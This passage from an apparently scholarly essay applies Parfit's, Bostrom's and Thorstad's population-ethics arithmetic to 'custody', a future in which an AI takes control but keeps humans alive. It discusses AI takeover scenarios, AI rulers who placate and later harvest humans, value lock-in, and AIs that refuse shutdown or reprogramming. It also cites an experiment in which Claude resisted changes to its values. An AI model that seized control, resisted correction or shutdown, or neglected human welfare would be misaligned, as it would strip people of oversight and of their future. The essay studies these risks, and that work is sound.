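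On the space baseline, Parfit's 99 percent war is closer to peace than custody is, whereas on the Earth-only baseline custody was slightly closer. The war's position on the scale is still about equal to the survivors' chance of recovery, since Bostrom counts a delay of even several million years as brief. Even if that chance were one in a million, the war would be ten billion times as far from extinction as a custody in which the AI killed nobody. Someone who finds it monstrous to prefer the deaths of 7.92 billion people to a peaceful life under an AI has a reason to doubt the total view, the space baseline or both. But the preference follows from the same reasoning that led Parfit to care so much about the last one percent.

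People who have not been born yet account for nearly all of the loss, so it is much smaller for anyone who thinks only existing people matter, though it may not disappear. In the 2003 paper Bostrom argues that some people alive now might live to see a settled universe, because medicine might one day stop ageing. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about one percent. Those people might then live for billions of years with much greater mental powers. If he is right, custody could be a terrible loss even for the present generation, unless the AI offered them something similar on Earth.

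The figures count only human lives, so they leave out whatever the AI does with the rest of the universe. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed future is a rich and capable civilization of machines that lack consciousness. If the AI built that, only the people on Earth would have any welfare. Greaves and MacAskill consider the opposite case, where an AI that has taken over settles the stars with an enormous workforce of other AIs whose lives matter morally. A total view that counts those lives would not treat everything beyond Earth as a loss. If they were as numerous and as good as the human lives they replaced, the universe would be about as good as it would have been in peace, and whether humans survived on Earth would make almost no difference to the total.

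### If settlement is uncertain

Peace might never have led to settlement. Let q be the probability that it would have, on Bostrom's biological estimate, and suppose that humanity would otherwise have stayed on Earth for the full billion years. The expected value of peace is then (1 − q) × 10^18 + q × 10^34 life-years. Dividing custody's 10^18 by that sum gives, very nearly:

**position = 1 ÷ (1 + q × 10^16)**

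| Probability of settlement (q) | Position of custody |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10^-18 | 0.99 |
| 10^-16 | 0.5 |
| 10^-14 | 0.01 |
| one in a trillion | 0.0001 |
| one in a million | 10^-10 |
| 1 percent | 10^-14 |
| 100 percent | 10^-16 |

Custody is closer to peace only if q is below 10^-16, about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 53 times in a row. For emulations, the 10^16 in the formula becomes 10^36, so q would have to be below 10^-36, about the chance of 120 heads in a row.

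Averaging custody's positions on the two lines overstates its value because it treats the lines as equally long. If q is 1 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that custody gives humans everything they would have had and a 1 percent chance that it gives them almost nothing by comparison, so the average position is 0.99. But the distance from extinction to peace is 10^18 life-years on the Earth-only line and 10^34 on the space line. A 1 percent chance of losing nearly all of the 10^34 far outweighs a 99 percent chance of keeping all of the 10^18. The 99 percent is only the probability that custody will turn out to have deprived humanity of nothing.

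Most of the arguments about q aim to show that it is not tiny. Newberry notes that humans launched two Voyager probes towards interstellar space in the 1970s, with much weaker propulsion than engineers could use now. Nuclear power could in principle push a ship to several percent of the speed of light. He gives less weight to work on travel between galaxies, which is only theoretical, though it relies on standard physics. Greaves and MacAskill ask whether learning that our civilization will spread across many solar systems would be as surprising as winning the lottery. If it would be less surprising, q is far above 10^-16, since the odds of winning a lottery jackpot are usually no worse than one in a few hundred million.

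A civilization that could settle the galaxy might still decide against it or never agree to pay for it. But one can think that humanity will probably stay at home without being so sure of it that one would expect to be wrong only once in ten thousand trillion such predictions.

Newberry considers an extremely cautious reader who gives humanity a one in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of settling anything larger. He reports an expected future of 10^28 lives for this reader, but that cannot follow from his inputs, because it exceeds his total for a Solar System certain to be settled. The inputs imply about 10^23. Even with that lower figure, custody would fall at about 10^-7 on the scale.

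### Should tiny probabilities of vast value count?

Multiplying by 10^34 lets a very small q outweigh everything else, and many people think this shows that something has gone wrong. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but if you choose it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and nobody will be saved. Philosophers call a decision theory *fanatical* if it always favours such gambles once the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their own argument to fail, and say that nobody can yet settle the matter with confidence. Bostrom admits in a note that theories which add up value have unresolved problems with extremely small chances.

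The objection does not apply when the choice is only between peace and custody. If settlement fails, humans in peace still have their billion years on Earth, which is all that custody offers. Peace is therefore at least as good as custody whether or not settlement succeeds, so preferring it involves no gamble.

Maximizing expected welfare can be plainly fanatical when peace is dangerous. Suppose that q is one in a trillion, so that custody is at 0.0001. Someone who maximizes expected welfare should then turn down certain custody for a peace that carries a 99.9 percent risk of extinction. In nearly all the cases where humanity survived, it would live on Earth for a billion years, just as it would have in custody. The only reason to take the risk is the one in 10^15 chance that humans survive and also settle the universe.

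Treating every probability below some threshold as zero would avoid it, but then an undetectable change in q could move custody from one end of the line to the other. With a threshold of one in a million, custody would be at 1 if q were slightly below the threshold and at 10^-10 if q were slightly above it. The rule also depends on how we describe the future. Any particular history of settlement, with specific stars settled in a specific order, is less likely than one in a million even if settlement of some kind is probable.

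Greaves and MacAskill summarize a more general reply by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who start with a sure benefit and replace it step by step with gambles, each offering a very slightly lower chance of a much larger prize. Each step looks like an improvement, but the last gamble offers almost no chance of winning anything. Anyone who ranks options consistently and rejects the last gamble must refuse some step, however much larger the prize becomes and however little the chance falls. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that refuse such a step timid. They show that timid theories lead to extreme caution in some cases and can make the right choice depend on how things are going in places the choice cannot affect.

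This reply has less force against someone who is only deciding about custody, because it depends on prizes that grow without limit. Suppose a person will always accept half the chance of winning in exchange for ten times the prize. If she starts from custody for certain, 16 trades bring the prize to 10^34 life-years, the limit for biological people, and her chance of winning to one in 65,536. She can refuse any longer odds and still have accepted every such trade. If the prize is 10^54 life-years of emulated people, she can make 36 trades, and her limit falls to about one in 69 billion. So a person can be moderately cautious, avoid the worst gambles and still think that a small chance of settlement matters a great deal.

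Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities may not be small enough for the objection to apply. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, or a seat belt to drive 500, when the risk of dying is about one in a million, and nobody considers this fanatical. Wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive lowers the risk by about one in a billion, though people may wear it for other reasons. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any everyday decision shows that a one-in-ten-billion chance is worth acting on, but they add that our intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable.

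If we use those examples as a rough guide to q, the objection does not apply when the chance of settlement is one in a million or higher. A reader who puts the chance at 1 percent is dealing with an ordinary small probability, and she places custody at 10^-14. She may still refuse to risk near-certain extinction for peace, since the chance of both surviving and settling space could then be tiny even though q is not. Below about one in ten billion, the objection applies in full, and someone who accepts it may ignore settlement and move custody back to 1. Between those values, whether the objection applies is disputed.

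No position in the dispute puts custody near the middle of the scale. Even if q, the chance of settling space, is one in ten billion, where ignoring settlement starts to look reasonable, custody is at only one in a million. To put it between 0.01 and 0.99, a person would need a q between 10^-14 and 10^-18 and would have to take probabilities that small at face value, though nobody can estimate the chance of settling space that precisely.

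## Would peace really have led to so large a future?

Humanity could avoid Parfit's war and still die out a century later from an engineered disease, another war or some unforeseen danger. The calculations so far included uncertainty about whether humans would settle space, but they assumed that humans would certainly survive for a billion years on Earth. If humans might die out early even after choosing peace, the value of peace on the scale has to be an expected value that accounts for both early extinction and space settlement. The more likely humans are to destroy themselves, the lower that value is and the higher custody sits on the scale.

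### How long a dangerous peace lasts

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out how much smaller the future could be. He starts from Parfit's comparison and from the high estimates of existential risk that many of Parfit's followers accept. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. At an Oxford conference in 2008, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. Thorstad rounds such figures to 20 percent a century and asks what follows if the risk stays at that level.

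In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human life is equally valuable, the risk of extinction in each century is the same number r, and every catastrophe kills everyone. Humanity gets through the next century with probability 1 − r, through the next two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these up gives the number of centuries humanity can expect:

**(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r**

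If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, humanity's expected survival is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which comes to 4 centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is 999 centuries. With a billion people alive throughout, 4 centuries contain 4 × 10^11 life-years. The Earth-only baseline had 10^18, which is 2.5 million times as many.

For humanity to last Bostrom's billion years, the world would have to be extremely safe. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century, some 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' estimate for this century. He recalculates Bostrom's 10^16 future lives on Earth as 10^12 at a risk of 0.1 percent a century, 10^11 at 1 percent and only 4 billion at 20 percent.

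Thorstad also criticises people who calculate the value of removing one danger as if there were no others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by one percent in relative terms. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. In their most favourable model, saving a life-year costs between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad finds that it costs between $50 and $200 if the total risk from all causes is 20 percent. The cost is higher because the descendants of most people the programme saves from disease would die out from something else, as would the descendants of most people whom peace saves from Parfit's war.

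At a constant risk that high, humanity would also almost certainly die out before it settled the universe. The far edge of the Milky Way is about 130,000 light-years away, so no ship could reach it in under 1,300 centuries. At a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity's chance of lasting that long is about 10^-126, so even a future of 10^34 life-years would add almost nothing to the expected total.

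### A custody that ranks above peace

Suppose an AI keeps a billion people safe on Earth for one million years, with the same welfare they would have had in peace. They live 10^15 life-years. If peace would have brought 4 × 10^11 life-years, people live 2,500 times as many under custody, which puts it at 2,500 on the line. Even if the risk in peace were only 0.1 percent a century, custody would be at 10.

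This breaks the rule of giving peace and custody the same protection from early extinction, and only the AI could justify that. In a note, Thorstad mentions Bostrom's idea that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but leaves it for another occasion. A custodian could be such an entity, since people it watched closely could not fight a nuclear war or release an engineered virus. Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000 a century. By Thorstad's formula, a humanity that faced no other risks could expect to last 9,999 centuries, or almost a million years.

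So people in custody could expect about a million years if the AI removed every human-made danger, did nothing about the natural ones and posed no danger itself. The last condition is the hardest to believe. The AI would have to keep its motive for sparing humans through 10,000 centuries of copying, repair and redesign, and never lose control to another AI without that motive. If the risk of extinction per century is c in custody and r in peace, and the population is the same in both cases, custody's position on the scale is (1 − c)/c divided by (1 − r)/r. With a 20 percent risk in peace, custody is at about 25 if its own risk is 1 percent, at 1 if the risk is 20 percent, and at 0.25 if it is 50 percent. Custody ranks above peace on this model only if the AI is less of a danger to humans than they are to themselves. How long custody might last depends on its terms.

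The figure of 2,500 also depends on Thorstad's assumption that every catastrophe kills everyone. He assumes this partly because, on many views, other catastrophes leave little of value behind, but custody of this kind leaves far more than his dangerous peace contains. Many pessimists think that misaligned AI accounts for a large part of the risk, and some takeovers might leave people in custody. If the risk never falls, a catastrophe is certain eventually. Suppose that one catastrophe in ten leads to a million years of custody. Peace then includes a one in ten chance of custody, which adds an expected 10^14 life-years to its own 4 × 10^11 and lowers custody's position from 2,500 to about 10. If half of all catastrophes led to custody, its position could not be above 2.

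### Would the danger pass?

The obvious reply is that risk will not stay at 20 percent. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils" when they acquire the technology to destroy themselves, and become safe if they learn to limit its use. What we can call the dangerous-period hypothesis holds that risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

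Thorstad adds this to his model by letting the risk per century stay at r for N centuries and then fall permanently to a lower level. The expected future is the average of a dangerous future and a safe one, weighted by the chance of surviving the dangerous period, (1 − r)^N. The table uses his formula with r at 20 percent and compares the result with a million years of safe custody.

| Length of dangerous period | Expected future if risk falls to 0.1% a century | Position of custody | Expected future if risk falls to one in a million a century | Position of custody |
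|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 641 centuries | 16 | 640,000 centuries | 0.016 |
| 10 centuries | 111 centuries | 90 | 107,000 centuries | 0.09 |
| 20 centuries | 15 centuries | 650 | 11,500 centuries | 0.87 |
| 50 centuries | 4 centuries | 2,500 | 18 centuries | 550 |

Peace comes out ahead only if the period of danger is short and the safety that follows is nearly complete. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first has good reason to work hard at surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does.

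*High risk, low reward* examines several reasons for expecting such safety. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that they give few details and that the improvements one can describe look too small. Several countries each contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. A world government would therefore care about at most twenty times as many people as the government of one of these countries does, and would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. But risk has to fall by a factor of 200,000 to go from 20 percent to one in a million.

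Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from an economic model in which consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well spends more and more on safety until risk approaches zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Engineered diseases and hostile AI come from new technology, and safety research can produce dangerous technology too. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Societies also don't allocate their resources well when most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

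Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord's figures imply that natural causes make up less than a thousandth of this century's risk. Settlers could carry a virus between planets, and an AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars. The distances between stars might eventually protect people, since news of a disaster could arrive years before the disaster did. But humans would need many thousands of years to spread that far, and the future would be so large only if the dangerous period were short.

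These objections are good reasons not to take the hypothesis for granted. Thorstad himself concludes that the arguments for it are inconclusive, which is much weaker than saying it is almost certainly false.

### How a small chance of safety changes the sum

Peace can have a large expected future even if the danger will probably not pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that risk falls to one in a million after two centuries, and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. She expects 0.1 × 640,000 + 0.9 × 4 centuries of peace, or about 64,000. A million years of custody is then at 0.16, near extinction. If she were certain that risk would stay at 20 percent, custody would be at 2,500. With a 1 percent chance that the danger passes, custody is at 1.6, and custody and peace are equal when that chance is about 1.6 percent.

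It would be a mistake to average the possible risks before calculating how long humanity would survive. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent a century. The average is about 10 percent, which seems to give humanity 9 centuries. But humanity would last 4 centuries on average at the higher risk and 999 at the lower, so she should expect about 500. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, explains that the effective risk falls over time in such cases because each century humanity survives is evidence that the risk was low all along. After ten centuries of survival, her probability for the lower figure would have risen from 50 to 90 percent.

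Tarsney examines whether our actions can make a lasting difference. In his main example, a philanthropist has $1 million to spend either on public health, which would add 10,000 healthy years of life, or on reducing the risk of extinction in the next thousand years. The second choice makes a difference only until some later event cancels it. A civilisation saved today may destroy itself in the year 5000. Or, if humans do die out, another intelligent species may evolve to take their place. Tarsney assumes that these events occur at a constant yearly rate, so the chance that the difference has survived shrinks exponentially with time.

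He also allows the value at stake to grow. In his model, humans begin settling space in the year 3022 and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. The settled region is a sphere, so the number of stars, and with it the population, grows with the cube of the time elapsed. Total life-years therefore grow with the fourth power of time. A civilisation with a tenth of the risk lasts ten times as long on average and accumulates about 10,000 times as many life-years.

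Tarsney reports his results as the value of the $1 million grant, which he thinks could raise humanity's chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14. Dividing the results by that increase gives the value of the whole future from 3022 onwards. The table treats all his cancelling events as extinctions and compares the results with a peace in which a billion people stay on Earth.

| Risk of extinction per century | Life-years if humans stay on Earth | Position of million-year custody | Life-years if humans settle space | Position of million-year custody |
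|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 10^12 | 1,000 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 6 |
| about 1% | 10^13 | 100 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1% | 10^14 | 10 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^-8 |
| 0.01% | 10^15 | 1 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^-11 |

If humans stay on Earth, a tenfold fall in risk moves custody by a factor of ten. If they settle space, a fall from 10 percent to 1 percent moves custody from well above peace to very near extinction. Counting from today would make peace somewhat less valuable, because humanity has to survive until 3022 before it can start settling space. Its chance of surviving that long is 37 percent in the first row and at least 90 percent in the others.

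Tarsney then asks how much confidence in the favourable assumptions a reasonable person must have. He suggests at least a one in a thousand chance that humans will settle space if they survive the next thousand years, and at least a one in a thousand chance that the yearly risk will then be no more than one in a million. The joint chance of one in a million makes the grant for reducing extinction risk at least 47 times as valuable as the one for public health, even if in every other case humanity stays on Earth at a risk of about 10 percent a century. The expected future is then about 2.4 × 10^19 life-years. On a scale where extinction is 0 and peace with that expected future is 1, a million years of custody would be at 0.00004 and a billion years at 0.04.

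Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities may not accept this, because nearly all the value of peace here comes from a one in a million chance. Tarsney worries that the case for his philanthropist's grant could rest on much smaller probabilities, of 10^-18 or less. But those are so small mostly because the grant is unlikely to prevent extinction, which doesn't affect how good custody is compared with peace. The table also leaves out Tarsney's more extravagant assumptions about settlement, involving much faster ships or huge numbers of simulated minds. An anonymous reviewer told him that some of these might deserve a probability as low as 10^-1000.

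### Fewer people than the universe could hold

Humanity might stay small even if it survives. Thorstad complains that estimates of the future population usually give the number of people a place could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people will have. Worldwide, women now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than 5 in 1965, and in many rich countries the figure is well below the two or so needed to keep a population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the world average settled at 1.66, only another 20 to 30 billion people would ever be born.

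At 100 years each, those people would live 2 to 3 × 10^12 life-years. A million years of custody with a steady population of a billion would add up to 10^15 life-years, which puts custody between 330 and 500 on a scale where peace is 1. But it would be odd to assume that people in custody keep replacing themselves when people in peace do not. If people had the same habits in both, the population would shrink just as fast under the AI, and custody would be back at 1. Custody comes out ahead in this projection only if the AI gets people to have more children, or if losing control of the future somehow makes them want to.

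The projection would also have to hold for a very long time, as would the small-family norm that could keep the population small after Parfit's war. Thorstad doubts that groups with large families will eventually reverse the decline, because their birth rates are falling too and children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size. But he accepts that the projections may be wrong and invites readers to use their own views.

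He applies similar reasoning to space. Settlers who find an empty planet have no immediate reason to leave it. If they take a thousand years to fill each one, and the next star is five light-years away, humanity spreads at 0.005 times the speed of light, a twentieth of the speed that Tarsney assumed. By any given date it would have reached about one eight-thousandth as many stars. With a risk of 1 percent a century, this slower spread raises million-year custody from 0.0006 to about 4. With a risk of 0.1 percent, custody is still only 0.0005. Slow settlement therefore matters much more to someone who expects humanity to remain in moderate danger than to someone who expects it to become safe.

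### How good would a human future be?

Humans might also survive and fill the galaxy but waste most of the opportunity. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 percent. But he expects that if we survive, the future will be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. The best feasible future here means one better than 99.99 percent of those that could plausibly happen.

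MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a single mistake could remove most of a future's value. People might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them badly. They might wrongly believe that only bliss matters, and fill the universe with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge. Or, if only bliss does matter, they might waste their resources on friendships and knowledge. Whoever reached the stars first might keep control of them. The inhabitants of such a world might be content, and so have little reason to look for the mistake.

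To show how these mistakes compound, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest multiplying the factors that make a future good. Suppose there are five, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is one half, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 percent of the others scores 0.48, about fifteen times the average. These numbers are only an illustration, and the result assumes the factors are independent. If societies that handle one issue wisely tend to handle the others wisely too, the average product is higher.

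On the space baseline, even a loss this large barely changes custody's position. Bostrom's biological estimate for the settled universe put custody at about 10^-16. If that estimate describes the best future and peace would bring only a tenth of it, the position becomes 10^-15. Allowing for a 20 percent chance of extinction this century raises it to 1.25 × 10^-15. For custody to be halfway along the line, peace would have to bring only two parts in 10^16 of what was possible, or no more than two Earths' worth of good lives.

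MacAskill adds that danger and waste may go together, because a world that only just avoids extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated afterwards. Someone who expects both should lower the value of peace by more than either estimate suggests on its own. But of the mistakes the two philosophers list, only failing to spread beyond the Solar System could reduce the good in a future enough to nearly cancel a factor of 10^16, and the probability of settlement already covers that.

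Suffering could reduce the value of the future more, because it subtracts from the total. Allowing for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count four to ten times as heavily as happiness. At a weight of ten, a settled universe would be worth nothing overall if life on one planet in eleven were as bad as life on the other ten was good. With any more such planets, peace would be worse than extinction, and a decent life in custody would be better than both. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. Even if he is wrong, custody is unlikely to be near the middle of the line, because the happiness and suffering of 10^16 planets would have to cancel out almost exactly, leaving a surplus of only a few Earths.

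## What difference do the terms of custody make?

Most of the calculations so far have given people in custody an intact Earth and ordinary human lives. An AI could offer them much less. It might keep ten million people instead of a billion, keep them for a century instead of a geological age, or keep them in conditions that make life a burden. On the total view, these terms combine into one product:

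**value of custody = people × years × welfare per year**

Welfare is 1 in an ordinary good year, 0 in a year no better than not existing, and negative in a worse year. Dividing the product by the value of peace gives custody's position. The table assumes that humanity would have its full future in peace, which is 10^18 life-years on the Earth-only baseline and 10^34, Bostrom's biological estimate, on the space baseline. If humanity might die out early even in peace, every position moves further from 0 by the same factor.

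| Terms of custody | People | Years | Welfare per year | Position, Earth-only | Position, space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 1 | 10^-16 |
| Worse lives | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| Fewer people | 10 million | 1 billion | 1 | 0.01 | 10^-18 |
| Shorter custody | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 | 0.001 | 10^-19 |
| Small, short and poor | 10 million | 1 million | 0.5 | 5 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-22 |
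| Today's people live out their lives but have no children | 8 billion | 40 | 1 | 3 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-23 |
| Lives slightly worse than nothing | 1 billion | 1 billion | -0.1 | -0.1 | -10^-17 |

On the Earth-only baseline, custody can fall almost anywhere on the scale, depending on its terms. It stays nearer to peace than to extinction only if the three factors together keep more than half their value, and even a million years on an intact Earth would keep far less than half.

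The childless world would be fairly comfortable for everyone now alive, since nobody dies early. Yet it ranks below a reserve where ten million people live half as well for a million years, because the reserve contains about 16 times as much welfare. Someone who counts only existing people would choose the childless world.

On the space baseline, the best and worst terms in the table are both within 10^-16 of extinction. Unless humans get out of custody, how an AI treats them makes almost no difference to how much of peace's value survives, though it could matter enormously to the people themselves.

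### Lives worse than nothing

In the last row, a life of 100 years is only as bad as ten good years are good. Many people might not notice that such a life had negative value. But custody contains 10^16 of these lives, so their total value is -10^17, a tenth of the magnitude of the value of peace on Earth. Extinction has a value of 0, so on the total view it is better than this custody. Suppose someone could choose between certain extinction and a gamble that leads to either peace or this custody. On the Earth-only baseline, she should gamble only if the chance of peace is better than one in eleven.

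Bostrom accepts that one existential catastrophe can be a benefit if it prevents a worse one. He also notes that some theories of value allow states much worse than death, but he sets them aside. If each year in custody were as bad as an ordinary year is good, custody would be at -1 on the Earth-only baseline, as far below extinction as peace is above it.

If quality of life is below zero, a larger population and a longer duration make custody worse, so an AI that makes people miserable does less harm if it keeps fewer of them for less time. Ten million people living at -0.1 for a million years would put custody only a millionth below extinction on the scale.

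Lives might get that bad in a future like one that Bostrom calls dismally flawed, in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem. Powerful technology is available, but nobody uses it to help them. Bostrom does not say whether their lives are worth living. An AI might produce something like this if it wanted humans to exist but did not care how they fared. It could relieve the misery with very little of its resources, but it would have no reason to do so.

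*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes how an AI could neglect people while pursuing a goal that seems to favour them. In its economic model, human consumption has two parts and the AI values only one. The AI cuts the other to the minimum because that part uses resources without contributing to its goal. The paper uses the model to explain extinction, with fresh water or breathable air as the neglected part, but the model applies equally to things people can survive without. An AI that aimed to maximize the number of living humans would supply food and medicine, but might not supply privacy, beauty or work worth doing. The paper also lists psychological harms that could build up under AI rule, including loss of purpose and social ties.

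Even an AI that aimed at human welfare would have to choose between more people and better lives. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that maximizes the sum of welfare and one that maximizes the average. The first would fill the planet with people whose lives were barely worth living, which is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. The second would keep the population low, perhaps by limiting births or by killing. The position on the line does not determine which is better, because ten billion people at 0.1 contribute as much as one billion at 1.

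If people in custody found life not worth living, they might stop having children, and custody would then end within a lifetime. This is a weak safeguard, because people have raised children through famine and slavery, and an AI could breed humans to keep the population stable. Bostrom thinks humanity should ideally be able to end its own existence, in the fairly unlikely case that long deliberation favoured doing so. In custody, humans would have that choice only if the AI allowed it.

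### Steady and fickle custodians

Good treatment does not guarantee that custody will last. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over the world's government with the support of a minority of humans, who win a global war against the rest. The survivors live pleasant and entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI systems that the new rulers deploy to placate them. Once the economy can run without people, the rulers harvest the biosphere, including humans, for materials and fuel. The humans do not foresee this because they no longer have the power to investigate security matters.

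Thorstad's constant-risk model also applies to custody. If the AI has the same probability h each year of killing everyone in its custody, they will survive for about 1/h years on average, as Growiec and Prettner also find. The next table assumes a billion people with ordinary welfare.

| Yearly chance of death (h) | Expected duration | Position, Earth-only | Position, space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 years | 10^-7 | 10^-23 |
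| one in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 10^-5 | 10^-21 |
| one in a million | 1 million years | 0.001 | 10^-19 |
| one in a billion | 630 million years | 0.63 | 6 × 10^-17 |

The last duration is shorter than 1/h because Earth becomes uninhabitable after a billion years. Custody stays in the upper half of the Earth-only line only if the yearly risk stays below about 1.6 in a billion.

Nobody knows h, and this uncertainty raises the expected duration, as it did for a peace of unknown danger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the custodian is perfectly steady and a 99 percent chance that it carries a risk of 1 percent a year. The expected duration is then ten million years, nearly all of it from the steady case. This puts custody at 0.01 on the Earth-only baseline. In general, if an unsteady custodian would last only centuries, custody's position is roughly the probability that the custodian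 is steady.

The best argument that an AI's goals would stay the same is that it has reason to protect them, since almost any change would be a loss by the goals it has now. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect an AI that takes over to lock in its values by default. They cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues observed Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, resisting changes to its values. If sparing humans is one of the locked-in goals, it should last as long as the others. An AI can also copy its goals exactly and check each copy, which no human dynasty could do.

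But a locked-in goal can still become deadly. In Growiec and Prettner's two-part model, the AI may lack the technology to separate what it values from what humans need to survive. In that case, people survive only until the AI invents that technology. A thousand peaceful years would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than under a constant yearly risk. An AI that keeps humans because they are useful poses a similar problem, since its reason to spare them disappears when it builds something more useful.

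A custodian may also reinterpret its goals when it redesigns itself or builds a successor. If it made one such change every century, it would make ten million in a billion years. To have an even chance of still sparing humans at the end, its chance of failure could be no more than about 7 in 100 million each time. The risk might fall after the early redesigns, so custody need not end, but even a very reliable custodian could easily fall short of a billion years.

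### A chance of release

Release means that custody ends and humans regain control of their future. Let r be the probability of release, and assume for now that it comes early and restores everything peace would have brought. Then:

**position = r + (1 − r) × position without release**

On the space baseline, the second term is at most 10^-16 in the cases above, so custody's position is almost exactly r. A one in a million chance of release puts custody at 0.000001, ten billion times its position in the base case without release. Doubling everyone's welfare from 0.5 to 1 for a billion years adds only 5 × 10^-17. On the total view, anyone negotiating with the AI should therefore give up almost any comfort for a slightly better chance of release.

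On the Earth-only baseline, release is worth much less because there is less to regain. A 10 percent chance of release raises the value of custody at half welfare from 0.5 to 0.55. In the base case it adds nothing, since people already have everything peace would have given them. It matters most to people whose lives are not worth living, for whom the same chance raises the value of custody from -0.1 to 0.01, just above extinction.

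The dominance of r on the space baseline has the ugly consequence that someone who maximizes expected welfare should prefer even terrible custody to extinction if there is a tiny chance of release. If a billion people spent a billion years in custody, and each year was a hundred times as bad as an ordinary year is good, their custody without release would be at -10^-14. A one in a trillion chance of release would outweigh that suffering a hundred times over. The doubts about tiny probabilities of vast value apply fully here, because the victims would almost certainly suffer without ever being released.

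Release matters to custody in the way that recovery matters to Parfit's 99 percent war. On the space baseline, the war is at about p, the chance that its survivors recover, and custody is at about r, the chance of release. So custody ranks above the war only if release is more likely than recovery. Even someone who thinks Rodriguez's 97 percent is far too optimistic, and puts recovery at 60 percent, would have to put release above 60 percent to rank custody higher.

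Release seems less likely than that. People in custody might have enormous advantages over the survivors of a war, including a full population and working universities. But an AI can study every escape attempt and prevent the next one, whereas the cold and poor soil that war survivors face do not adapt to their efforts. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI in control of the important decisions would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, because it could not pursue its goals if they did.

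Time might help. Bostrom argues that the longer a period we consider, the less likely humanity is to stay at a middling level of technology throughout. Eventually it breaks out upwards or collapses. He applies this even to a stable global regime that blocks progress, and custody may be unstable in the same way. Let g be the chance of release each year. If g and h are both small and constant, the chance that release comes before death is:

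**r = g ÷ (g + h)**

If the yearly chance of release is one in 100,000 and the yearly chance of death is one in 10,000, r is about 9 percent. If the chance of death falls to one in a million, r rises to about 91 percent. A safer custodian therefore helps even on the space baseline, because people have more time in which they might be released. But if the custodian becomes more erratic, so that g and h both double, r does not change.

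The two baselines can give opposite rankings of the same custodians. For example, one AI might keep a billion people content for a billion years and never release them, while another will probably kill everyone within a few hundred thousand years but has a 1 percent chance of releasing them first. The first AI is better on the Earth-only baseline, by 1 to about 0.01, but the second is better on the space baseline, by 0.01 to 10^-16.

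All this requires g to be a real probability. Discussing what it would mean to destroy humanity's potential, Carlsmith (2022) observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a good future may remain "open" to an AI ruler in the sense that it could choose one if it wanted, just as he could jump out of a window, though he won't. A custodian could always release humanity in this sense. If it never would, g is zero, and waiting a billion years does not make release any more likely.

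### What would be left

Even a very late release might lose humanity only a small share of its future. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the future at stake. He cares more that humanity ends up on a path towards gathering most of the resources it can reach and using them well. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the loss from galaxies receding beyond reach at about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, humanity would lose 0.02 percent of its future after a million years in custody, and about 1 percent after fifty million. The yearly loss is still large in absolute terms. One part in five billion of 10^34 life-years is 2 × 10^24 life-years, or two million times what humans would have in a billion years on Earth.

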